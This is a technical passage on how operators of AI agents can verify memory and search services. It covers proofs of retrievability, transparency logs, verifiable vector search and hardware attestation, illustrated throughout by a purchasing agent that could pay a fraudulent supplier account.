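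Blum's group also described offline checkers, which report an error only after a batch of requests. They need only a constant number of accesses per request on average and no cryptographic assumptions. An offline checker could audit the day's reads every evening, but the agent would already have made its payments.

### Testing records that nobody has requested

A hash reveals damage only when the agent reads the record, which may be years after the provider lost it. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues point out in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that a provider may hide a loss to protect its reputation, or discard data that customers rarely read and resell the space. A proof of retrievability lets the agent check whether the provider still has the data without downloading all of it.

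*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) starts with a simple version of this check. Before uploading a file, the operator computes several keyed hashes of it, each with a different key. For each test, the operator reveals one key and asks the provider for the corresponding hash. This works, but the provider must read the whole file every time, and the operator must store a hash for every future test.

Their own method hides random check blocks, called sentinels, among the file's encrypted blocks. The provider can't tell a sentinel from data. To run a test, the operator asks for the blocks at some of the sentinels' positions and compares them with the values it expects. If the provider has lost 20% of the file, each sentinel has about a one-in-five chance of revealing the loss, so checking a hundred would almost certainly reveal it. The sentinels typically add about 2% to the file's size, and the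 whole encoding adds about 15%. The operator can use each sentinel only once. The method of Ateniese and colleagues allows any number of tests, because it attaches a small tag to every block and lets the provider combine the tags into a proof of just over a kilobit.

An operator with a Merkle tree already has a rougher version of such a test, since it can request random records and check them against the root. If the provider has lost x of f records and the operator requests c different ones, the chance of finding at least one loss is

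P = 1 − (f − x)/f × (f − 1 − x)/(f − 1) × … × (f − c + 1 − x)/(f − c + 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next record is intact, given that all the earlier ones were. When c is small compared with f, the chance of detecting a loss is close to 1 − (1 − x/f)^c. For a 99% chance of detecting a 1% loss, 0.99^c must be at most 0.01, so c must be at least 459. The proofs for 459 records take up about 294 kB, not counting the records themselves.

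| Records lost out of 1,048,576 | Random records needed to detect it with 99% probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 |
| A single record | 1,038,091 |

The size of the collection hardly affects the chance of detecting the loss of a given percentage of records. But if the provider has lost only the bearing supplier's record, testing 459 of the 1,048,576 records has about a 0.04% chance of finding the loss. Even testing a fresh sample of that size every day for a year would find it only about 15% of the time.

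The usual remedy is an error-correcting code, which adds redundant blocks so that the operator can rebuild a few missing ones. With 8 extra blocks for every group of 100, any 100 of the 108 restore the whole group. A small loss then does no harm, and sampling catches a large one. Ateniese and colleagues put the chance of a successful attack as

P(attack) = P(damage) × (1 − P(detect))

The operator encrypts the extra blocks and shuffles them so that the provider can't tell which blocks belong together. A provider that knew the groups could make one unrecoverable by destroying nine of its blocks, and a test of 459 out of about a million blocks would detect the damage only 0.4% of the time.

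This would be awkward for a memory that changes daily and that the provider has to search. It suits a company that searches its own copy and uses the provider for an encrypted backup. Backups also need testing most, since nobody reads them until something has gone wrong.

In *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, Shacham and Waters define a scheme as secure if one could extract the customer's data from any provider that passes the test. Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that a provider can pass and then refuse to return the data, so a company that can't risk losing its memory still needs a second copy elsewhere.

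### Old versions and diverging histories

Rollback returns an entire memory to an earlier state. A single agent that has stored the latest root detects it at the next read, because the records and neighbouring hashes from the old state can't produce that root.

The weak point of this check is that it relies on a remembered root, and many agents run in temporary environments that disappear after each task. If a new session gets the root from the provider, the check shows only that the provider's answers agree with each other. Signing the root doesn't solve this, because the signature on an old root is still valid. *MemLineage* (2026), a design for agent memory that appends every entry to a Merkle tree, anchors the root when the host program starts. Such an anchor has to be stored somewhere that neither the provider nor the temporary environment controls. Restoring the operator's own machine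 from a backup can also bring back an old root, and the provider could then serve the matching old records and still pass the check.

Checking is harder when several agents share a store. Suppose one agent reads the company's mail and records changes to supplier data, while another pays invoices. In March, the mail agent records a supplier's new bank account and updates its root. The provider doesn't tell the payment agent, which still has the old root, so the old account passes its check. If the provider keeps showing the two agents separate histories, each will find its own history consistent.

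*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) describes a network file system for untrusted servers that restricts this kind of equivocation. Each user signs a summary of the state of all files after every operation, including a count of the operations that user has seen from each user. Suppose both agents agree on the counts (2, 1), meaning two operations by the mail agent and one by the payment agent. The mail agent records the new account and signs (3, 1). The provider hides this update from the payment agent, which reads the old account and signs (2, 2). With an honest provider, it would have signed (3, 2).

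Without an attack, the later of two summaries has counts at least as high for every user. Here, one summary has a higher count for one user (3 against 2) but a lower count for another (1 against 2), so neither summary can have followed the other. If either agent sees the other's new summary, it detects the attack.

Li and colleagues call the resulting guarantee fork consistency. If one agent accepts a change by another, the two had identical views of the data at least until that change. A provider that hides one agent's change from another therefore can't show either agent the other's later changes without being detected. This assumes that the provider can't forge signatures and that each agent remembers its own last operation.

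Fork consistency doesn't protect the first payment. If the mail agent records the new account and goes offline, the payment agent can't detect that anything is missing. Li and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable unless some trusted party is online. They suggest a small trusted machine that updates one file every five seconds. If an agent sees a recent update, the provider can't have separated that agent from the others for more than about five seconds.

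The purchasing company has an easier option because it owns all its agents. It can keep the current root in its own small database, which every agent checks before reading and updates when writing. A lock on the database prevents two agents from changing the root at once. This arrangement prevents a split, but the agents must wait or accept a weaker guarantee when the database is down.

### Logs with independent witnesses

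The customers of the hosted supplier directory can't share such a database, since they are separate companies that may not know of each other. They can still detect a split with a transparency log, which is a public list that the provider can only add entries to. A Merkle tree covers every entry, and the provider regularly signs a checkpoint containing the number of entries and the tree's root hash. One short proof can show that an entry is in the log, and another can show that a newer checkpoint extends an older one without changing the earlier entries.

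The makers of the programming language Go use a log like this to record a hash of every published version of a software module. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that users don't have to trust the log because independent parties continuously check it. An attacker can still publish a malicious version but can't hide its entry in the log.

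Filippo Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* uses fewer than 500 lines of code to add a log to a directory that gives the public encryption key for an email address. A supplier directory could work in a similar way. The agent would accept a bank account only with a proof that the entry is in the log, and each supplier would watch the log for false accounts added under its name. Valsorda writes that such logs are useless without monitoring, so the log would protect against fraud only if suppliers checked it before the fraud succeeded.

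The provider could still show one log to the supplier and another to the purchasing agent. To prevent this, independent organisations called witnesses remember the last checkpoint they saw. A witness signs a new one only if the provider proves that it extends the old one. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines the signature as a statement that, at a given time, this was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had observed. The witness does not claim that the entries are true.

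If a client requires signatures from t of n witnesses, a provider that shows two versions of its log needs t signatures on each. An honest witness signs only one version, so the provider needs at least 2t − n dishonest witnesses. That is three if four of five witnesses must sign, but only one if three of five must sign. The agent and the supplier must also rely on the same witnesses, because otherwise the provider could show a different log to each set of witnesses.

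CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a counting flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking software signatures. An operator could require confirmation from several logs, but the library didn't count confirmations by who ran the log, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement. Version 1.2.0 fixed this.

A server can also hide new entries from someone monitoring the log by sending an old checkpoint, which Valsorda's first version allowed. His fix, about 15 lines long, compares the time in the witnesses' signatures with the current time. The server publishes a checkpoint at least once a day even if nothing has changed, so a client can reject one that is much older than that.

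Even with a recent checkpoint, a directory of bank accounts could return a supplier's old account from February with a valid proof, because that entry stays in the log forever. To prevent this, the directory would also need a Merkle tree of current entries, with one place per supplier, and would have to record the tree's root in the log after every change. The agent would check the account against the latest root, and auditors would check that each root follows from the previous one and the logged changes.

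Permanent entries also conflict with deletion. Valsorda logs only hashes, and uses a secret key to compute the part that stands for the email address, so outsiders can't find an address by hashing guesses. If a user asks for deletion, the server stops helping anyone link the entries to that address. *MemLineage* keeps the log entry of a deleted memory and adds a marker with the reason. Its log entries are also hashes, so the text itself can still be deleted. A company that wants outside witnesses for its private memory could log only the roots, which would reveal when the memory changed but not its contents.

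### A product that promises verifiable memory

Walrus Memory stores an agent's records in encrypted form on a decentralised storage network. A server called the relayer handles requests and runs the search index. Walrus' *Persistent, Verifiable Memory* claims three properties that can be verified without trusting the relayer: every stored record has an identifier computed from its encrypted bytes, a public blockchain records who owns the memory and who may act on it, and the stored records survive if the relayer loses its index.

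A malicious relayer can't transfer ownership or forge permissions, and the customer can move to another relayer or run their own. These properties are useful, but they cover only part of what the purchasing agent needs.

| Property | What the three properties support |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | Yes for the encrypted record, if the operator compares its identifier with the one from the original write. |
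| Fresh | No. February's record keeps a valid identifier after March. |
| Correctly searched | No. The relayer picks the results from its own index. |
| True | No. A false record gets an identifier like any other. |
| Entitled to its authority | No. The blockchain controls who can act on the memory, not what a record may cause. |
| Confidential | Partly. Encryption protects the stored records, but the relayer's index contains embeddings, and the identifiers don't limit what the relayer learns from searches. |
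| Deletable | No. An identifier can't show that no other copy exists. |
| Available | Largely for stored records. Walrus's health check shows only that the relayer responds. |

Even the first row depends on how the operator checks. Walrus suggests reading the identifier from a search result and confirming that it leads to a stored record. But the relayer supplies that result and could include the genuine identifier of a different record. To detect this, the operator has to keep the identifier it received when it wrote the record, fetch the encrypted bytes, decrypt them and compare the text with what the relayer returned. Walrus has planned but not yet released a function that would reconstruct a memory from its stored record.

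An operator could check that records are up to date by keeping its own list of the current identifier for each label, or the root of a Merkle tree over that list. The claim that nobody has to trust the relayer is accurate for the three properties but misleading for an agent that pays whichever account the relayer's search ranks first.

### When the provider writes the records

All these checks compare a record with what somebody committed to earlier. With managed memory, the provider's model writes the record, so the operator never had it. If the email gives an account ending in 4471 and the model writes 4417, a hash of the record shows only that the wrong number hasn't changed since.

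An operator that follows AWS's advice has the same difficulty. Each time the service rewrites a record, the old tag stops matching, and the operator has to tag the new text. If the operator does this automatically, it is in effect approving whatever the provider wrote.

*MemMark* (2026) describes a method for recording how a memory system reaches its decisions. For each sampled decision, the method stores a hash of the context, the options and the choice. It then puts the session's hashes into a Merkle tree and signs the root, so that nobody without the signing key can rewrite the recorded decisions unnoticed. These records would help an investigator reconstruct how the wrong account number got into the memory, but they don't make the choice correct, and a provider that runs the system and holds the key could still rewrite its own records.

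The operator therefore also has to commit to the originals. Before the agent sends a message to the memory service, the agent's software hashes the message and adds the hash to a Merkle tree whose root the operator keeps. The operator must also keep the message, encrypted if it is stored with a provider, because nobody can recover the text from its hash. The service should state which messages each record came from. Otherwise, the operator has to search the originals.

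Before a payment, the agent's software can then fetch the original message, check it against the root and confirm that the message contains the account number in the record. An ordinary program can check account numbers, amounts and dates this way. For a recorded claim that the supplier "prefers early payment", a person or another model has to read the original and judge whether the supplier said so.

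## Checking that the search returned the right records

The purchasing agent can check an account number against the original message before it pays. But it can check only the records the service returns, and authentic records can mislead when a relevant one is missing. Suppose an employee noted last week that nobody should pay the bearing supplier until the company's dispute over a delivery is resolved. When the supplier's invoice arrives, the agent searches its memory for anything relevant to the payment. The service returns nine unaltered, up-to-date records about the supplier but omits the employee's note, so the agent pays.

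Hashes and Merkle proofs for single records can't reveal the omission, because the agent searched by meaning and had no label to ask for.

The provider may have stopped the search early to save computing time, deliberately dropped the record, or given its place to another. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a provider that boosts favourable coverage of a sponsor, or answers from an outdated version of the data. The supplier directory could likewise rank a paying advertiser above a better match, and every entry it returned would still be genuine.

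### What counts as a correct search

An operator can't simply demand the closest records. Approximate search misses some of them even when the provider is honest, and proving the exact answer for the purchasing agent's memory would mean covering all 1.07 billion multiplications. Older methods for exact search prove that no closer record can lie in the part of the collection the provider didn't search, but Zhou and colleagues explain that these methods need far too much computation when embeddings have many entries.

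Researchers therefore aim for a narrower property, which *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls service consistency. A commitment binds the provider in advance to one exact index, and both sides agree on a search method and its settings. An answer is correct if it is exactly what this method returns on this index. By this definition, a search can miss the payment hold and still be correct, as long as an honest search would have missed it too.

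### How graph search works

In HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), the kind of graph that Compass also searches, the nodes form layers. The bottom layer contains every record, and each higher layer contains a small fraction of the one below. A search has four stages:

1. It starts at a fixed node in the top layer and keeps moving to the neighbour closest to the question, until no neighbour is closer than the current node.
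2. It continues from the same node one layer down, and repeats this until it reaches the bottom layer.
3. There it keeps a list of the closest records found so far, up to a maximum called ef. At each step it takes the closest record on the list that it hasn't explored, computes the distances of that record's neighbours to the question, and updates the list.
4. When it has explored every record on the list, it returns the closest ones, for example the first ten.

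Suppose ef is 2, and the list contains records at distances 5 and 8. The search explores the record at distance 5 and finds neighbours at distances 3, 7 and 9. The list keeps the two closest records, at distances 3 and 5, so the record at distance 8 drops out before the search has looked at its neighbours. If the payment hold is one of those neighbours and no other explored record links to it, the search will miss it. With an ef of 4, the record at distance 8 would have stayed on the list.

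A higher ef finds more of the closest records but takes more computation. A provider that promised an ef of 64 but used 16 would avoid much of that computation.

### Replaying the search

The simplest way to check a graph search is for the agent's software to repeat it. The operator builds the graph and puts every node into a Merkle tree. Each node's hash covers the record's identifier, its embedding and its list of neighbours. The operator signs the tree's root and the search's starting point, then gives the graph to the provider.

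With each answer, the provider sends the data for every node whose distance it computed, along with the hashes needed to check these nodes against the root. The agent's software checks the nodes, runs the same search on them and compares the results. The search method has to be deterministic, so that the same question always produces the same search.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with 12 records. The search starts at record 1, whose neighbours are records 5, 6 and 12. It then explores record 12 and finds record 9, which is the closest. It also computes the distances of records 3 and 11, which are no closer, and stops. The provider therefore sends seven of the 12 records.

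Suppose the provider leaves out record 9, the payment hold. When the agent's software explores record 12, it finds 9 in the list of neighbours but has no data for it, so it rejects the answer. The provider can't delete 9 from the list, because the hash of record 12 covers the list. Stopping the search early doesn't help the provider either, because the agent's software determines when the search is over.

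The drawback is the amount of data the agent has to receive. Zhou and colleagues tested this method on 999,000 embeddings with 3,072 entries each. A single answer came with 77.61 MB of evidence, and transferring it took 72.8% of the total time. Embeddings made up 93.1% of the evidence, or about 5,900 embeddings at four bytes per entry. After about 160 searches, the agent would have received as much data as the whole set of embeddings contains.

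### VIDA: checking distances without the embeddings

Zhou and colleagues' own system, VIDA, lets the agent check each distance without receiving the record's embedding. It relies on a property of the usual distance formula:

distance² = ‖q‖² + ‖r‖² − 2(q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + q_d r_d)

The agent's software has the question's embedding q, so it can compute ‖q‖. The length of the record's embedding, ‖r‖, is a single number that the operator can put into the Merkle tree in advance. That leaves only the sum of products in brackets, called the inner product.

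The tree contains a commitment to each embedding instead of the embedding itself, and the commitment's size doesn't depend on the number of entries. The provider sends the commitment, the claimed inner product, and a proof that the committed embedding and the question have this inner product.

A search may need thousands of such proofs, so VIDA combines them into one. Take the question (3, 1) and the records (4, 1) and (5, 2), which have inner products of 13 and 17. The provider's software hashes the commitments and the claimed inner products to get a number z, and adds up the embeddings with weights z and z². If z is 2, the combined embedding is

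2 × (4, 1) + 4 × (5, 2) = (28, 10)

and its inner product with the question is 28 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 94. The agent's software combines the claimed inner products with the same weights and also gets 2 × 13 + 4 × 17 = 94. It can combine the commitments in the same way, so a single proof about the combined embedding covers both records.

False claims of 11 and 18 would also pass this test, because 2 × 11 + 4 × 18 is also 94. But the provider would have to know z before choosing them, and z is computed from a hash of the claims, so changing the claims changes z. If z were 3, the false claims would fail because they total 195 and the true ones total 192. In practice, z is so large that the provider has no realistic chance of finding false claims that pass. Using one combined proof instead of separate ones made searches 91.9% faster on average.

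VIDA also arranges the Merkle tree along the links of the graph, because a search moves from neighbour to neighbour. Each record's entry in the tree includes the commitments and lengths of its neighbours, so the provider needs to send only the entries of records that the search explored. In the example, the provider sends the entries for records 1, 9 and 12 instead of all seven, and the agent needs two extra hashes instead of four.

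On the embeddings with 3,072 entries, VIDA cut transfer time by up to 99.2% compared with ANNProof, an earlier system that sends the embeddings. The whole process, from question to verified answer, was up to 6.6 times as fast. The difference was larger on a slow connection of 40 megabits per second, where VIDA took 0.63 seconds and ANNProof took 16.7.

ANNProof, the older system, can be faster for small searches. Both systems have a variant that adds a compressed version of each embedding, from which the agent can compute a minimum distance. If that minimum is already too large, the exact distance is unnecessary. When Zhou and colleagues asked for ten records with a recall of 75%, this variant of ANNProof took 118 milliseconds and VIDA's took 242. ANNProof's variant was also faster at a recall of 90%. The purchasing agent makes small searches like these, so its operator should test ANNProof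 first, as it is also the simpler system.

VIDA assumes that the operator builds the index honestly and that the agent's software follows the protocol, while the provider may cheat in any way. Its data structures took 5.5 times as long to build as ANNProof's and used more than twice the space. VIDA also doesn't hide the records or the questions from the provider. It suits an agent's own memory when the operator can build the index but doesn't want to run the search service. A company that searches its own working copy doesn't need a proof.

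### Proofs that keep the collection private

The provider owns the supplier directory and may not want to show customers how it is organised. Each VIDA answer reveals the links and distances of the records that the search visited, so a competitor could piece together much of the index by asking many questions.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that somebody did a computation correctly while revealing nothing else about the private data used. The provider's software records every intermediate value of the search and turns the rules of the search into equations that these values must satisfy. It then produces a short proof that it has values satisfying all the equations and matching the committed index.

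Ordinary programs are hard to translate into equations because they make choices as they run. Suppose a program sets y to either x₀ or x₁. In equations, this becomes

b(b − 1) = 0

y = (1 − b)x₀ + b·x₁

The first equation restricts b to 0 or 1, and the second uses b to select a value. A normal program would compute only the value it needs, but here the provider has to compute and prove both. The number of equations also has to be the same for every question, so a search that stops when it runs out of promising records is hard to express this way.

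Some steps are much easier to check than to carry out. Instead of proving every step of sorting a list, the provider can supply the sorted list and prove that it contains the same values in ascending order. Suppose the distances are 8, 3 and 5, and the provider claims that the sorted list is 3, 5, 8. For a random number α, the proof compares

(α − 8)(α − 3)(α − 5) and (α − 3)(α − 5)(α − 8)

If α is 10, both products are 70. If the provider had replaced the 5 with a 6, the second product would be 56. The provider must choose both lists before it learns α, so it can't pick a false value that makes the products match.

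### V3DB: proofs when the client asks for them

Qiu and colleagues built V3DB around a search method that is easier to turn into equations than HNSW. Like Tiptoe, it sorts the records into groups of similar meaning, though it can search several groups for each question. It also shortens each embedding to a code. To do this, it cuts the embedding into pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a table of standard pieces. A search then takes five steps:

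1. It computes the distance between the question and the centre of every group.
2. It selects the closest groups.
3. It computes the distances between the pieces of the question, measured from each selected group's centre, and the standard pieces.
4. It estimates the distance of every record in the selected groups by adding up the distances for the pieces in its code.
5. It returns the records with the smallest estimates.

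V3DB gives every group the same number of places, so the number of equations never changes. It moves records out of groups that are too full and adds dummy records to the others. Each time the provider publishes a new version of the collection, it also publishes a commitment to that version.

The provider normally answers without a proof. If the client challenges an answer, the provider has to prove that it came from the agreed search on the committed version. The client therefore has to keep the question's embedding, the answer and the commitment, and the provider has to keep old versions for as long as clients may challenge them.

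Qiu and colleagues timed proof generation on a server with 256 processor cores. For SIFT1M, a standard test collection of a million embeddings with 128 entries each, a proof took 6.4 seconds at a less accurate setting and 29.2 seconds at a more accurate one. For embeddings with 960 entries, the times were 13.4 and 264 seconds. In separate tests with smaller collections, clients could check a proof in about 13 milliseconds or less, but producing a proof in the largest of these tests required 447 GiB of memory.

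The search itself is not very accurate. On SIFT1M, the closest record came first for 45% of questions at the setting that needs less computation and 50% at the more accurate one. A version without proofs did about equally well, so the losses came from the search method rather than from the changes that make it provable. The closest record was among the first hundred results for 87% and 96% of questions at the two settings, respectively. An agent could therefore request a hundred records and rank them itself, if the service also returned their texts or full embeddings.

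*VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) keeps the groups but drops the short codes. It scores every record in the selected groups exactly, which removes the error from compression, and its proofs cover that scoring. Like Tiptoe, it still misses records in the other groups.

### Atlas: a private proof of graph search

HNSW doesn't have this limitation, because every step depends on the distances found so far. That also makes an HNSW search harder to prove correct. Avramov and colleagues explain that, unlike some kinds of result, an HNSW result can't be checked without repeating the work that led to it, so their system, Atlas, proves every step of the search.

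Avramov and colleagues rewrote HNSW so that it always takes a fixed number of steps. In Atlas, the upper layers form a single graph, where moving down a layer is just another link. HNSW keeps one list of results and another of records to explore, while Atlas uses a single list and marks the records it has already explored. The researchers proved that this gives the same result as HNSW if the number of steps is large enough. On collections whose embeddings are whole numbers, a step limit that let 95% of searches finish lowered the share of questions with the right first result by at most 0.8 percentage points.

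Another mark shows whether the search has already encountered a record, so that the same record doesn't enter the list twice. A dishonest provider could exclude the payment hold by falsely marking it as seen. The equations therefore require that every record marked as seen appeared at an earlier step, and that no record counts as new more than once.

The proof also has to show that every record and link matches the committed index. A simple method would process the whole index for each question. Atlas does most of this work once, when the provider builds the index, so the work needed for each proof depends on the length of the search and not directly on the number of records.

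The table gives the results for settings at which the closest record came first for more than 90% of questions. The server had 96 cores.

| Collection | Records | Entries per embedding | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT1M | 1 million | 128 | 0.80 s | 40 ms | 16.5 kB |
| BIGANN-10M | 10 million | 128 | 1.22 s | 50 ms | 16.5 kB |
| BIGANN-100M | 100 million | 128 | 1.98 s | 70 ms | 16.5 kB |
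| Deep10M | 10 million | 96 | 1.83 s | 58 ms | 14.5 kB |
| GIST1M | 1 million | 960 | 36.66 s | 1.94 s | 75.5 kB |

A proof took only about 2.5 times as long with a hundred times as many records. Longer embeddings add more time. A proof for GIST1M took 46 times as long as one for SIFT1M, which has the same number of records, partly because GIST1M's embeddings are longer and partly because it needed a much more thorough search to reach 90%. The purchasing agent's embeddings have 1,024 entries, so its operator should expect times closer to the last row than to the first.

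Avramov and colleagues also measured how the quality of a language model's answers depends on proving time. They connected Atlas to a complete RAG system and scored the answers with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. With their most thorough search, a proof took 13.3 seconds, and the system scored 73.6 on SQuAD, a collection of reading questions, and 70.0 on the validation questions of TriviaQA, a trivia collection. Shortening the embeddings to 128 entries reduced the time to 4.3 seconds but lowered the scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points, depending on the collection.

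### How the systems compare

The Atlas team also compared its system with three others. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs for a search that sorts records into groups, as V3DB does. Jiang and colleagues prove HNSW searches, as Atlas does, but their proofs reveal how many steps the search took in each layer.

| Test | Atlas | Other system |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, answer quality and proving time | F1 of 60.3 in 2.5 s | VeriRAG: 46.9 in 6.6 s |
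| TriviaQA validation questions, answer quality and proving time | F1 of 51.3 in 3.2 s | VeriRAG: 41.1 in 38.7 s |
| HNSW search with the same settings, one processor thread | 18.6 s | zkRAG: 51.5 s |
| SIFT1M, closest record first for about 50% of questions | 0.64 s | V3DB: 29.2 s |

VeriRAG's proofs also take longer as the collection grows. Avramov and colleagues report that the time rose from 6.6 seconds on SQuAD to 96.2 seconds on KILT, the largest collection in the comparison.

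All of these comparisons come from the Atlas team, which has an interest in the outcome. The team ran Atlas on hardware similar to the other teams' and compared the results with their published times. The V3DB figure matches the one Qiu and colleagues report, but it comes from V3DB's slower setting. At its faster setting, V3DB took 6.4 seconds and put the closest record first for 45% of questions instead of 50%, so Atlas's advantage would be about tenfold instead of 45-fold. For zkRAG, Zhou and colleagues cite about 26 seconds per question on SIFT1M, half the time in the table. The settings probably differ, which is a good reason for operators to ask a provider for measurements on their own data.

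Atlas seems to have an advantage over search by groups because it finds the closest record more often and takes less time to prove the result. Its advantage over zkRAG is smaller and less certain.

### How often to ask for a proof

If every proof takes 13.3 seconds, proving 10,000 searches takes about 37 hours of computing. Proving a random 1% of them takes 22 minutes. Suppose the provider falsifies a share f of its answers and the agent challenges a share c of them at random. The chance of catching at least one false answer in n searches is

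P = 1 − (1 − f × c)ⁿ

If the provider falsifies 1% of searches and the agent challenges 1% at random, each search has a 0.0001 chance of exposing the provider. The chance of detection is 63% after 10,000 searches and reaches 99% after about 46,000.

This works well against a provider that routinely shortens its searches. If the provider shortened every search and this changed half of the answers, the agent would have a 99% chance of noticing after about 920 searches, which would include about nine challenges. But a provider or dishonest employee who hides the payment hold only once, for one large invoice, has a 99% chance of going undetected.

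A contractual penalty doesn't fully solve this problem. With a 1% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. For a false payment of €50,000, that is over €5 million. An employee who cheats without the company's knowledge wouldn't pay the penalty anyway.

The operator should therefore choose which searches to challenge based on what is at stake. The agent could demand a proof for every search that precedes a large payment, and wait for the proof before paying. If this applies to 200 of the 10,000 searches, the proofs take about 44 minutes in total. The agent can challenge a random sample of the remaining searches afterwards. The provider must not be able to predict this sample, so the agent should choose it only after receiving the answers.

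If the operator might need to convince a court or an auditor, it should also have the provider sign each answer together with the question and the commitment. Otherwise, a provider that sent a false answer and can't prove it correct could claim it had sent a different one.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The systems differ in who builds the index, and this largely determines whom the operator still has to trust.

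| | Replaying the search | VIDA | V3DB | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the index | The operator | The operator | The provider | The provider |
| What still depends on honesty | The operator's index and the agent's software | The operator's index and the agent's software | How the provider built the index | How the provider built the index |
| What the client learns about the index | Embeddings and links of the visited records | Links and distances of the visited records | Nothing beyond the answer | Nothing beyond the answer |

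A provider that builds the index can cheat before the first search. It could include the payment hold in the graph but link no other record to it. Every search would then miss the hold, yet every proof would still be valid. With V3DB, the provider could put the record in a group where nobody would look for it. It could also give an advertiser's entry a false embedding that lies close to many common questions. Avramov and colleagues treat index quality as a separate matter and point out that existing techniques could prove, for example, that the index's links connect similar records.

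An operator can test for some of this fraud by searching for records that it knows are in the collection. If a search with the exact wording of the payment hold doesn't return it, even though the proof is valid, the operator has reason to inspect the index. Suppliers could test their own directory entries in the same way. An approximate search can miss a record even when no one has tampered with it, so a single failure doesn't prove fraud.

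None of these proofs shows whether the records are true. If a fraudster's notice of new bank details is among the closest records, a provider that quietly filtered it out couldn't produce a valid proof.

The proof also refers to one commitment, which may be out of date. Qiu and colleagues leave it to the application to establish which commitment is current, for example with a transparency log. This is harder when the memory changes often, because V3DB needs a new version and commitment after every update. In their tests, building the index for a million records took between 39 seconds and 76 minutes. A directory that publishes a new version every night could work with that delay, but an agent that needs to find a note it wrote a minute ago could not.

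V3DB and Atlas both start from the question's embedding and don't prove that it matches the question. If the provider computes the embedding, it could embed a different question and run a correct search for that one instead. The simplest solution is for the operator to run the embedding model itself and send the result. Otherwise, the provider would need a different kind of proof to show that it ran the model correctly. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents such proofs for language models. For one run of a coding assistant, the proof took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check.

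A provider can also refuse to answer or to produce a proof. The agent should treat a missing proof like a failed one and hold the payment until a person has investigated. The contract should set a deadline for proofs, because a provider could otherwise blame every refusal on a technical fault.

The company can also look up records by label instead of searching by meaning when a label is enough. If it files every payment hold under the supplier's number, the agent can check for a hold before each payment with about a kilobyte of hashes from the Merkle tree, instead of a proof that takes several seconds to compute.

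## Relying on attested hardware instead of proofs

Proving a single search or one run of a language model can take a provider seconds or minutes. This makes proofs impractical for managed memory, where a model reads every conversation and rewrites the records. An operator can instead ask the provider to run the service inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change.

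The processor encrypts whatever the protected program keeps in main memory, so an administrator who copies it gets only ciphertext. The processor also isolates the program from the operating system and the software that divides the server among customers. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

### How the agent checks what is running

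When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of the code it loads, which engineers call the measurement. It can then sign a statement about the program, the attestation:

attestation = Sign(k, measurement ‖ H(p) ‖ n)

Here k is a private key that belongs to the processor, p is a public key that the program has just created, and n is a random number from the client. The check works as follows:

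1. The agent's software sends a new random number n to the service.
2. The program in the TEE gets an attestation from the processor and sends it back with p.
3. The agent's software follows the certificates from the signature to the chip's manufacturer and checks that the firmware has no known flaw.
4. It checks that n is the number it sent, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation, and that the measurement is the one it expects.
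5. It opens an encrypted connection using p. Only the program in the TEE has the matching private key, so the provider's operating system can't read the traffic.
6. Only then does it send the keys to its records.

MemTrust, a design for agent memory by Zhou and colleagues, builds this check into the start of an ordinary encrypted connection. The check adds 150 to 250 milliseconds once per session.

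The signature is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the signing key. With AWS Nitro Enclaves, for example, AWS's software signs the measurement, so Nitro can protect the operator from a memory company that rents machines from AWS, but not from AWS itself.

### Where the check commonly fails

The operator can't tell from a hash what a program does. Somebody has to compile the source code and get exactly the same measurement, which requires the provider to publish all the code and make the build reproducible. Outsiders couldn't compute the measurement of Context7's backend, for example, because its code isn't public. If the operator just takes the expected value from the provider, the program could pass the check and still copy every negotiated price to a log.

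Every update changes the measurement. In MemTrust, upgrading one Python package often means rebuilding the signed program, and changing an access rule also changes the measurement. The operator must either approve each new version before the agent can reconnect or accept any version the provider signs, which lets the provider replace the program at will. Zhou and colleagues plan client software that looks up the measurement in a transparency log. The log would make it hard for the provider to secretly give one customer a special version, but it can't show that a version is harmless.

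The protection also ends where data leave the TEE, for example when the service sends conversations to another company's language model. MemTrust can first replace names with placeholders such as "[PERSON_1]" and restore them in the answer, but MemTrust's designers acknowledge that the rest of the text may reveal who is meant. For example, "our only supplier of ceramic bearings" might identify the company to anyone in the trade. Alternatively, the service can run an open model on a graphics processor with its own protected area. Zhou and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 7% for language models on Nvidia's H100.

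A program with the right measurement can still have bugs. MemTrust includes a Python interpreter, and a hostile query that exploited a flaw in the interpreter could take over part of the service. The master keys are in a separate, more privileged part, so the attacker couldn't copy them, but could presumably read the records the service was processing.

Finally, the agent's software has to verify the attestation, which ordinary web libraries can't do. If the service accepts connections without attestation, an agent using such a library will get normal answers but no assurance about where they come from.

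### What MemTrust protects, and at what cost

MemTrust divides a memory service into five layers. The table lists the main protection for each and the overhead that Zhou and colleagues report.

| Layer | Protection | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The program encrypts data in blocks before they leave the TEE and uses a Merkle tree to detect old versions. | 15–20% less throughput for random access, under 8% for sequential access |
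| Extraction and update | Models extract records inside the TEE, or a proxy masks names. Dummy writes hide when new records arrive. | 20–30% more time on an ordinary processor, 5–15% with a protected graphics processor |
| Learning and evolution | The program merges records inside the TEE. Each record has its own key, which the program destroys to delete the record. | About 12% extra processor time for rewriting the database so that deletions don't show |
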